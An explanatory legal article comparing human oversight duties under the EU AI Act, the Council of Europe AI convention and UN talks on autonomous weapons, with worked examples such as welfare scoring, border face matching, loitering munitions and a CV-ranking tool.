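# Human oversight rules in the EU AI Act, the Council of Europe AI convention and autonomous weapons policy

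## The three sets of rules and their basic terms

Human oversight rules are legal duties and proposed norms that keep people in charge of decisions that a machine makes or suggests. Three sets of these rules stand out in Europe and at the United Nations: the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the AI convention), and the norms that governments and campaigners have proposed for autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. How much human involvement the law requires depends heavily on the decision, such as whether to refuse a benefit, stop a traveller or destroy a vehicle.

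Suppose a welfare office refuses a benefit after software has scored the application. Article 14 of the AI Act governs how the software is supervised if it is a high-risk system, the class of uses and products with the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to July 2026, the system must be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The staff who supervise it must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 14 does not require a person to decide each application. EU data protection law goes further by already requiring human intervention in certain automated decisions, as the researcher Cornelia Kutterer points out in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. The AI convention becomes relevant later, when the claimant wants to contest the refusal.

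Suppose border police stop a traveller because a camera system has matched her face with a photograph on a watch list. Article 14 requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm the match before the authority acts on it. The same paragraph exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. The rule also covers only remote biometric identification, in which a system compares a person's face with a database, typically at a distance and without her active involvement. A passport gate compares the traveller only with her own passport photograph. The definitions in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, class this one-to-one check as biometric verification,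 so the two-person rule does not apply to it.

In the last case, a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, dives on a vehicle and destroys it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), listed the Harpy, a loitering munition already in service, among weapons that operate without human approval of the specific target. No treaty expressly requires a person to approve that particular strike. The AI Act does not apply, because it excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does bind the people who plan and launch such an attack.

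### A product law, a treaty and a set of proposals

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is one of the EU's product-safety laws. Under these laws, a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and the CE marking indicates that it does. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk AI systems. The main duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or professional that uses it. Either may be a company or a public authority, and a provider outside the EU is also bound if it sells in the EU.

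This origin shapes the aim of oversight under Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Human oversight thus works partly like the guard on a machine, which protects people from hazards that the design could not remove. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but Article 14 does not yet protect the benefit claimant or the traveller. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties for the uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

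The AI convention is a treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. As a treaty, it binds states, so a software company has no direct duties under it. Each party must bring its own law and practice into line with the convention, but has considerable freedom in how it does so. The convention binds only those that have joined it, and only once it is in force for them. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026.

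The norms on autonomous weapons are looser still. States discuss them under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (the CCW), which 128 countries have ratified. The CCW works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes how the talks began as informal meetings in 2014 and moved to a standing expert group, and how the CCW's members endorsed the group's guiding principles in 2019. Those principles restate that the law of armed conflict applies and that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but they create no new prohibition. In November 2026 the CCW's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

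National policies cover some of what a treaty on autonomous weapons would. A 2012 United States defence directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British government promised that humans would always control the operation of weapon systems. A government can change such a policy without other states' agreement, which is one reason many states want a treaty.

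### Where the person stands

Lawyers and engineers place the human at four points, and much of the debate in this field is about which point is enough.

In the most demanding arrangement, a person must approve each decision or target the machine proposes before anything happens. This is called having a human "in the loop", and software of this type is a decision-support system. The two-person check on face matches works this way. A major advantage is that a lack of response is safe, because nobody stops the traveller if the officers are busy or the connection fails.

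A person can instead be "on the loop", which means that the machine acts unless the person watching it intervenes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for the power to intervene, including through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. This kind of oversight depends on having enough time to act and a working link to the machine. UNIDIR asked how anyone could keep control of a weapon when an enemy jams communications, or when two advanced forces fight at a speed that people cannot follow.

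A person can also limit the area, duration or kind of target beforehand and let the machine act within those limits. UNIDIR cites an early example, a Hague Convention of 1907 that restricted how long an unanchored sea mine could stay active. Defenders of ship-mounted anti-missile guns reason in the same way, since the operator knows what the sensors react to and decides where and for how long to switch the guns on. UNIDIR also notes that such limits might fail, because a force could reactivate the weapon at the end of each permitted period, and it would be hard to verify that a system out of radio range had stopped.

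Finally, a person may review the result afterwards. How useful this is depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. An official who reopens the benefit case can pay the arrears. An officer who reviews the face match can correct the watch list, though the traveller has already missed her flight. An inquiry into the strike on the vehicle can establish who is accountable and perhaps prevent the next mistake, but it cannot undo the harm to the people inside.

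These arrangements can be combined freely. A munition may need a person's approval at launch, fly within limits of time and area, and leave a record for investigators. The expert group accepted this in 2019, when it concluded that people can exercise responsibility for a weapon in various ways across its life cycle. That wording has diplomatic appeal because states that want approval of every target can accept it, as can those that want only careful testing.

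Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, is a weakness of every arrangement that relies on a person's attention. A clerk with this bias accepts the software's suggested refusals without really reading the files, so her approval adds no judgement. Article 14 names the problem and requires that systems reach the deployer in a form that enables supervisors to remain aware of it, especially where the software gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Awareness is a modest goal, since a clerk who knows about the bias may still have too little time to read each file. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute, told Andrews that supervisors sometimes make the opposite error and distrust a system whose decision was logical. He also criticised the common belief that a human check removes the need to worry about AI.

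### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law requires every attack to satisfy three principles, whatever the weapon. The vehicle under the loitering munition can illustrate each.

- **Distinction** obliges attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects: they may aim at an army truck, but not at a school bus.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage: they may not destroy one supply truck in a crowded market if dozens of shoppers would probably die.
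- **Precautions** are the practical steps that attackers must take to spare civilians: they check recent surveillance of the road, and wait until the truck has left the market if they can.

Distinction at first seems to be a problem of recognition, which better sensors might solve. Proportionality is harder to describe that way because it has no fixed formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain, and reasonable commanders disagree about how much civilian harm is too much. The phrase "meaningful human control" emerged from a dispute over whether a machine could ever apply such a rule, or whether the rule by its nature requires a human conscience.

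### Two vocabularies

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned systems. The ministry described an aircraft that searches for targets and reports them to a supervisor, and wrote that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step. It held that this would be "entirely legal" provided that the controlling system properly assessed principles such as distinction and proportionality. Two years later a defence minister, Lord Astor, assured the House of Lords that weapon systems would always remain under human control.

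*Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign organisation Article 36 (whose name is unrelated to the AI Act's numbering), criticised both statements. It attacked the doctrine note for treating proportionality as a matter of software testing, when the law depends on people who make moral judgements and could choose to break the rules. It also found the minister's promise too weak, because somebody always sets certain parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so on a generous reading every such weapon is already under "human control". The organisation therefore called for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, with three minimum conditions. First, the people responsible need adequate information about the target area, why the system has suggested an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack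 by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control has to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

The phrase "human control" was already in use, for instance in a 2010 statement by a group of experts in Berlin, but UNIDIR credits Article 36 with the longer term "meaningful human control". Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) introduced it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2013, and many states welcomed it there in May 2014 as a basis for discussion. By the time of Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), campaigners were defining fully autonomous weapons as those without it.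 UNIDIR noticed that speakers often dropped the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether people should control each attack, the weapon's critical functions or the weapon system as a whole. The institute did not think a precise definition was essential, because the law of armed conflict has long used undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

The civilian vocabulary comes instead from guidelines that an expert group advising the European Commission presented on 8 April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists their seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Agency means that AI systems should help the people they affect or serve to make informed decisions, and should support their fundamental rights. Oversight refers to the mechanisms around the system, which include human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop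 and "human-in-command" approaches. In the last of these, people decide whether and how to use a system at all. The requirements are based on four ethical principles, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

Only part of this passed into binding law. Recital 27 of the AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, repeats that AI should respect human dignity and personal autonomy and work in a way that people can appropriately control and oversee. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties. Article 14 does impose duties, but its title, "Human oversight", drops the word "agency", and its stated aim is to reduce risk.

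In ordinary English, oversight and control differ in who does the work. A manager oversees a building site by watching other people build and stepping in when something goes wrong, while a driver controls a crane by making it move. Oversight assumes that the activity can run without the overseer, and Walter says it requires at least the ability to intervene in an algorithm's decision or overrule it. Control implies more power over the result and, with that, responsibility for it. UNIDIR found "control" more precise than "loop" and less passive than "judgment", and observed that Article 36's phrase implicitly makes people responsible for the decision on each attack.

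The legal texts do not strictly separate oversight from control, and a stop button is plainly a form of control. But a person can have either without much of the other. A commander who sends a munition beyond radio range for twenty minutes over an empty stretch of sea has no oversight of it in flight, though by limiting the time and area she has controlled much of what it can hit. A clerk who monitors a scoring system and may query single results, but has no say over the threshold for refusal, has oversight of the system and very little control over what it does.

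## Which systems each rule covers and which it leaves out

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, so a lawyer for the benefit claimant would first check whether the scoring software is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be high-risk because of the product that contains it or because of the use its provider intends for it.

### Regulated products and listed uses

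Under the product route, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. It is high-risk only if those laws also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale, so this route excludes AI in products that manufacturers may certify themselves.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed this route. According to the law firm Cooley, an AI function that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically bring high-risk duties if its failure would endanger nobody. Under the Omnibus, most high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. Makers of AI-enabled machines instead follow the EU's Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add health and safety requirements. A factory worker's power to stop an AI-controlled machine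 will therefore depend mainly on that regulation rather than on Article 14.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which covers only the specific uses it lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss many examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

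The EU AI Act's high-risk list clearly covers software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission excludes tax remission and companies' claims for reimbursement. A police system that rates the terrorist threat to a whole district is also left off the law enforcement list if it does not evaluate individuals. A drone that spots people at sea is high-risk if it alerts a border patrol, but not if it is used only for search and rescue.

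As the drone example shows, whether a system is covered depends heavily on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes a high-risk use.

The high-risk duties also leave out systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. Cooley notes that the provider may keep selling further units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. AI components of the EU's large databases for visas, asylum and borders have until the end of 2030.

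### Exceptions when a person keeps the real assessment

Even a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision's outcome. Article 6(3) sets four conditions for this exception, and a system needs to meet only one. The European Commission would not require a separate risk assessment, but it reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

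- The system performs a narrow procedural task. It may sort visa documents into fixed folders or mark exact duplicates. It may not label documents as "useful" or "less useful", because that is already a judgement about the evidence.
- The system improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision qualifies, but proposing a substantially different decision does not.
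- The system detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It may tell a benefits office that an official's completed eligibility checks differ from earlier ones in similar cases. It must not replace or influence the official's assessment without proper human review.
- The system performs a preparatory task. It may find the legal provisions and internal guidelines that an official needs. A recommendation on the particular application goes too far.

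None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about an individual, such as health, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting from applicants' finances whether they will commit fraud is profiling, but sorting them by age may not be. The benefit software would therefore remain high-risk even if the provider could show that it only prepared an official's decision. The rule also protects staff, so a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions loses its exception if it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

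Under these exceptions, the more of an assessment a system leaves to a person, the less likely the Act is to require human oversight of it. This is often sensible, since paying a trained person to oversee software that finds duplicate files would waste money. It is less clearly sensible for tools that only translate asylum interviews, which the draft guidelines also exempt. A mistranslated sentence can damage an applicant's credibility, and an officer who does not speak the language may never notice the error.

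Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot exempt a system from the high-risk category merely by adding a person to the process. Software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud is high-risk even though a case handler then investigates, because the flag itself can lead to delay or suspension. A chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a specific application is also high-risk. The guidelines give automation bias as a reason for including AI lie detectors used at borders, even where an officer makes the final decision.

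Other examples in the same guidelines do treat human review as a reason for exemption. A tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits is exempt because it only summarises and the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. This reasoning depends on the case handler doing that review, yet the exemption frees both the provider and the welfare office from the Act's high-risk duties, including those on human oversight. If the case handler reads only the summary and it omits a diagnosis, the claimant has to rely on other law, such as data protection or administrative law.

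Providers judge for themselves whether an exception applies, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A provider cannot escape the rules by splitting a scoring tool into harmless-looking modules, because components that jointly influence a decision count as one system. If a welfare office changes the summary tool so that it recommends decisions, the office may take on the provider's duties.

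The 2026 amendments kept both the exceptions and the duty to register exempt systems. The Commission had proposed ending that duty, but Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this and only simplified the procedure, according to Cooley.

### Military, defence and national security

The EU AI Act does not cover an army's targeting software, whatever its risk. Article 2(3), which the legal blog Verfassungsblog quotes, excludes systems in so far as they serve "exclusively" military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exclusion therefore also applies to a private contractor that analyses drone footage for an army. But software is not exempt just because soldiers operate it.

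Recital 24, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the reasons for excluding defence and national security. Defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital treats as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states and has its own operational needs and national rules. International law has no rules made for military AI, which weakens the reasoning on defence. The law of armed conflict governs attacks, but it has no counterpart to Article 14 for the software used in them.

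A military system can come under the Act later if it is put to another use. If an army lends the police a surveillance drone for a football match, Recital 24 brings the drone into scope, even though the loan is temporary, and makes the police responsible for ensuring that it complies. If a company sells one system for both military and police use, the company must comply from the start, although the army's own military use remains exempt. The European Commission reasons similarly that a system shared by police and an intelligence service may be high-risk, but that the intelligence service has no duties as a deployer.

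The drone is not high-risk just because it comes into scope. It must also have a use listed in Annex III or qualify through the product route, so Article 14's human oversight requirements may not apply.

The boundary between national security and ordinary public security is also hard to draw. Police who watch a railway station for terrorists could plausibly call their work either, but of the two, the Act covers only public security. Verfassungsblog warns that the national security exclusion will increase legal uncertainty. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, in the criminal law journal eucrim, reports that the Commission's guidance on the Act's bans emphasises a narrow reading of the exclusions. Courts have yet to show how far they will follow that reading when a government invokes national security.

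### Public bodies and companies under the AI convention

Under Article 3, each party to the AI convention must apply it to public authorities, and to private actors working on their behalf, when their AI activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention has no closed list of uses, so the welfare office could come under it even when using the medical summary tool that the AI Act exempts.

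For other private actors, states must address the risks either by applying the convention's own principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare which it will do. Ukraine chose other measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

On 15 May 2026, the European Union declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act, adding that other EU law "may also apply". This is formally the stronger option, but it probably gives private companies in the EU few new duties, and the Act's exceptions still apply. For example, the declaration alone would not require a private health insurer to provide human oversight of software that is exempt under Article 6(3).

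The remaining paragraphs of Article 3 limit the convention's scope. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes all "matters of national defence", wording that comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

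A state could therefore choose to apply the convention to its intelligence service, but it could not do so for its army's targeting software, which it would have to regulate under other law.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

On 4 September 2026, the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a "set of elements of an instrument", a non-binding list of points for a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons. Paragraph 25 describes the systems that the other paragraphs cover. The international lawyer Aurel Sari considers the description a mixed success in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

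The description starts with "one or more weapons and technological components operating together". An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Sari illustrates the difference with a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two could well be said to operate together. The expert group's chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

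The combination must also be "capable of" the functions that follow. Sari argues that, read literally, this phrase could cover parts of a network merely because they can contribute to targeting. States might then have to review ordinary sensors and software under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. He does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether states intended it. The phrase is also useful because a gun that can fire by itself would seem to remain an autonomous weapon even when its crew chooses to approve every shot.

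Those functions are "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and a system must perform all three to be covered. A camera that identifies tanks and ranks them by importance performs only the first two, because it does not attack anything.

The final text requires the engagement to happen "in a way that results in loss of life". The December 2025 draft did not include this phrase in its main sentence, and it stated that a lethal system is not excluded merely because a force can also use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury. Because "capable" applies to the whole description in the final text, a weapon that can kill is probably covered even when its user aims it at an empty radar station. Coverage is more doubtful for an interceptor that can only destroy incoming drones.

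Finally, all this must be possible "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The word "intervention" could in principle include choosing the type of target before launch, but then hardly any weapon would be autonomous. Article 36, the campaign organisation, found the same problem in the British promise of human control. The GGE on LAWS had avoided it in December 2025 by referring to intervention "in the execution of these tasks" and by specifying that a weapon does not fall outside the description just because an operator sets its target parameters. It makes sense to read the final wording the same way.

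The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported the paragraph before its adoption. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the characterisation in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to reduce its scope.

### The gap for software that recommends targets

A military decision-support system identifies possible targets, may rank them, and passes them to an officer. Armed forces have reportedly used such software in recent wars. It falls outside paragraph 25 because it cannot engage the target and because the officer's approval is a human intervention between selection and attack. The paragraph sets no standard for that approval, so accepting a recommendation after a few seconds counts as intervention just as much as accepting it after studying the evidence for an hour.

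Under the AI Act, recommending a decision about a particular person is a reason to treat a civilian system as high-risk, whoever signs the decision, because the test is the system's influence on that decision. The weapons text, by contrast, leaves out a military system that recommends a particular person as a target, because someone else approves the strike and the text covers only systems that can complete an attack alone.

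The gap has two limits. First, if someone can switch off the approval step in the settings, the software and the weapon together may be able to engage targets without a person. Second, on Sari's literal reading, a recommender that also feeds an autonomous weapon could count as a component of that weapon. The law of armed conflict applies regardless to the officer and to those who plan the attack. States may also discuss such software in the new UN forum on military uses of AI that Vestner and Cleobury (2026) describe in *AI in the Military Domain*.

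### Four cases compared

The AI Act covers armed police robots, since policing is not a military purpose, but the law enforcement uses listed in Annex III do not include the use of force. The listed uses are predicting who will become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling. A robot that recognises guns by their shape and shoots at anyone holding one might therefore not be high-risk unless it qualifies through the product route. If the robot finds suspects by their faces, the Act's biometric rules apply, including a ban, with narrow exceptions, on police using live identification in public places. The robot may fit the wording of paragraph 25, but the CCW covers armed conflict, not ordinary policing. The ICRC fears that such weapons will be used in policing too.

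Whether the EU AI Act covers military border surveillance depends on what the system is used to detect. Detecting migrants so that patrols can stop them is a listed border-control use if the army is the competent authority or acts on that authority's behalf. A system that watches only for an invading force is exempt. A system intended for both purposes must meet the Act's requirements when the provider sells it.

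| Case | AI Act | AI convention | 2026 elements text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare scoring tool | High-risk; profiling rules out the exceptions | Covered, as a public authority uses it | Not a weapon |
| Army target recommender | Excluded as military | Excluded as national defence | Outside if a person must approve each attack |
| Armed police robot | Covered, but high-risk only if it has a listed use or qualifies as a product | Covered, unless the state invokes national security | May fit the description, but only armed conflict is in scope |
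| Border surveillance run by the military | High-risk if used for border control; excluded if used only for defence | Covered for migration control; defence excluded, national security optional | Outside, unless it forms part of an autonomous weapon |

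## Supervision designed into the system

The AI Act's high-risk list includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools that rank applicants usually work. The tool extracts information from each CV and from the job description, converts both into lists of numbers, scores how well they match and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision. Article 14 requires the tool's provider, before selling it to employers, to make the recruiter's supervision possible.

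### What "effectively overseen" requires

Article 14(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the forms of human involvement in AI systems, contrasts this effectiveness standard with Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is naturally read as requiring a person to take part in the decision. A supervisor who only steps in when something goes wrong may protect applicants better than one who approves every ranking without reading it. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody has established what counts as safe enough.

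Oversight under Article 14(2) is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the main such risk for a ranking tool is discrimination. The provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. For instance, an employer might rank candidates for an executive post with a tool designed to screen engineers. The provider could have the tool display a warning when a job description falls outside the range it was tested on. The provider must also meet the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so it cannot rely on the recruiter's vigilance instead of checking the tool for bias.

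Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that suggests the order in which to read twenty CVs needs less supervision than one that automatically rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A built-in measure might stop the tool from sending a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73* adds that, where appropriate, a system should have operational constraints that it cannot override. The employer, as deployer, might review a sample of rejected applications each week.

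Read alone, Article 14(3) would let a provider leave all the oversight measures to the employer, but the European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, makes that harder to justify. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, use controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. If the provider could easily block rejections when the recruiter has not read the file, a line in the manual advising recruiters to read every file would probably not be enough.

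Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), goes further than the Act in a non-binding guide. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and it is wary of letting a system act and correcting it later. In hiring, each applicant would formally get a human decision, but a recruiter with 1,000 rankings to validate may click through them without reviewing them.

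### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies. A recruiter would need to know, for example, that the company tested the tool only on CVs in English and German, or that it often misreads CVs with two columns. Monitoring also requires figures for many applicants, because a recruiter cannot tell from a single ranking that the tool rejects nearly everyone with a foreign degree. The provider could supply a dashboard that compares rejection rates between groups and raises an alert when the gap passes a set threshold. AESIA advises providers to present such information in plain language for the people who make decisions and in technical terms for those who maintain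 the system.

The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The easiest measure is a warning on the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, draw others from proposals for reducing implicit bias in courts, especially in the United States: reminders built into the working interface, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that could reveal a pattern across many decisions. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong results so that the employer can see whether staff notice them. For example, the ranking tool might put an obviously well-qualified applicant near the bottom. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a wrong decision.

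The next ability is interpreting the output correctly. Suppose the tool gives an applicant a score of 0.82. Many such tools calculate cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The score then means that the CV resembles the job description in the tool's representation of them, not that the applicant has an 82% chance of doing the job well, and the provider needs to make this clear. Punzi and colleagues also ask how providers tell recruiters when the differences between candidates' scores are not statistically significant. Without that information, a recruiter may interview the tenth applicant and reject the eleventh because of random variation.

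The provider could also show which parts of a CV affected the score most, or how the ranking would change if the applicant had another year of experience. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to verify that such explanations accurately reflect how the system produced its result. Verifying this is difficult if the tool relies on another company's language model. The AI Act entitles the tool's provider only to fairly general documentation of that model, while regulators can see more. The provider must still show that the whole tool complies.

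Under Article 14(4)(d), the overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter cannot reverse the rejection of an applicant she cannot see, so she needs access to the full list of applicants as well as the shortlist. She also needs to be able to move people up the ranking, assess an unusual CV by hand and restore someone the tool has rejected. A delay before rejection emails go out would make reversal much more useful. If accepting the ranking takes one click but changing it requires a written justification, recruiters can override the tool but have a good reason not to.

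The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state. For an industrial robot, a safe state might just mean that the arm stops moving. If a recruiter stops the ranking tool after 600 of 1,000 applications, the remaining 400 should not disappear from the process. A sensible safe state would put all applications on hold, block automatic rejections and leave the original CVs available. AESIA recommends a means of immediate deactivation for every system, and notes that the organisation may also need a continuity plan to restore the process.

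These abilities are harder to provide for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. A recruitment agent that finds candidates, writes to them and books interviews might send hundreds of messages before anyone stops it. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), if reacting to problems is not effective enough, Article 14 obliges providers to design for oversight in advance as well. The recruitment agent might, for example, have to show its planned messages to a recruiter before sending them.

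### Instructions, logs and risk management

A recruiter will probably never meet the tool's developers, so she learns much of what she knows about it from the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to be concise, complete, correct and clear. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight measures, including any that the provider leaves to the employer. They must also describe performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Given the risk of discrimination, it is hard to see when this would be inappropriate for a ranking tool.

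The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 specifies the minimum the logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified each match. It sets no such minimum for recruitment and does not expressly require a tool that ranks candidates to record what the recruiter did with a ranking.

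AESIA recommends logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision. With both records, an employer can calculate how often recruiters change the ranking. A rate near zero does not prove automation bias, because the tool may be very good, but the employer has a reason to investigate if the logs also show that recruiters spent four seconds on each file. Punzi and colleagues ask providers, among other things, whether they log the candidates just below the cut-off and the model version in use. The version matters because an update to a third-party model can change the rankings without any change to the tool itself.

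Article 9 connects these duties by requiring the provider to identify and estimate risks, review data from actual use and adopt measures until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. In doing so, the provider must consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer. A tool for small firms without recruitment specialists may therefore need simpler explanations than one for a large personnel department.

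Article 9 also requires testing to ensure that the system complies with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14, against metrics and thresholds that the provider defines beforehand. So there is a good textual argument that a provider must test whether people can oversee the tool, and decide in advance what result would be good enough. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. An employer who gives one recruiter 400 applications a day creates a risk at least partly outside the provider's control.

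### Standards, checklists and tests with people

Providers will probably rely on a European standard for much of the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are preparing a draft standard for human oversight, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October. Human oversight was originally going to share a standard, prEN 18229-1, with logging and transparency, but by July 2026 that standard covered only logging, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

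In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to make the standards supporting the AI Act available by the fourth quarter of 2026. An enquiry that ran into that quarter left very little time to revise and approve the oversight draft. The delay matters because once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*, 2026). Danish Standards reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have standards and guidelines first. The ranking tool's provider has until 2 December 2027 to meet those duties.

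The table of contents published by DIN is more specific than Article 14 in several places. It lists separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for reaching a safe state. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. Other headings cover the time available to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, limits on the residual risk in measures that deployers carry out, and both awareness of automation bias and testing for it. But the draft applies across sectors, so it is unlikely to specify how many bad rankings a recruiter should catch.

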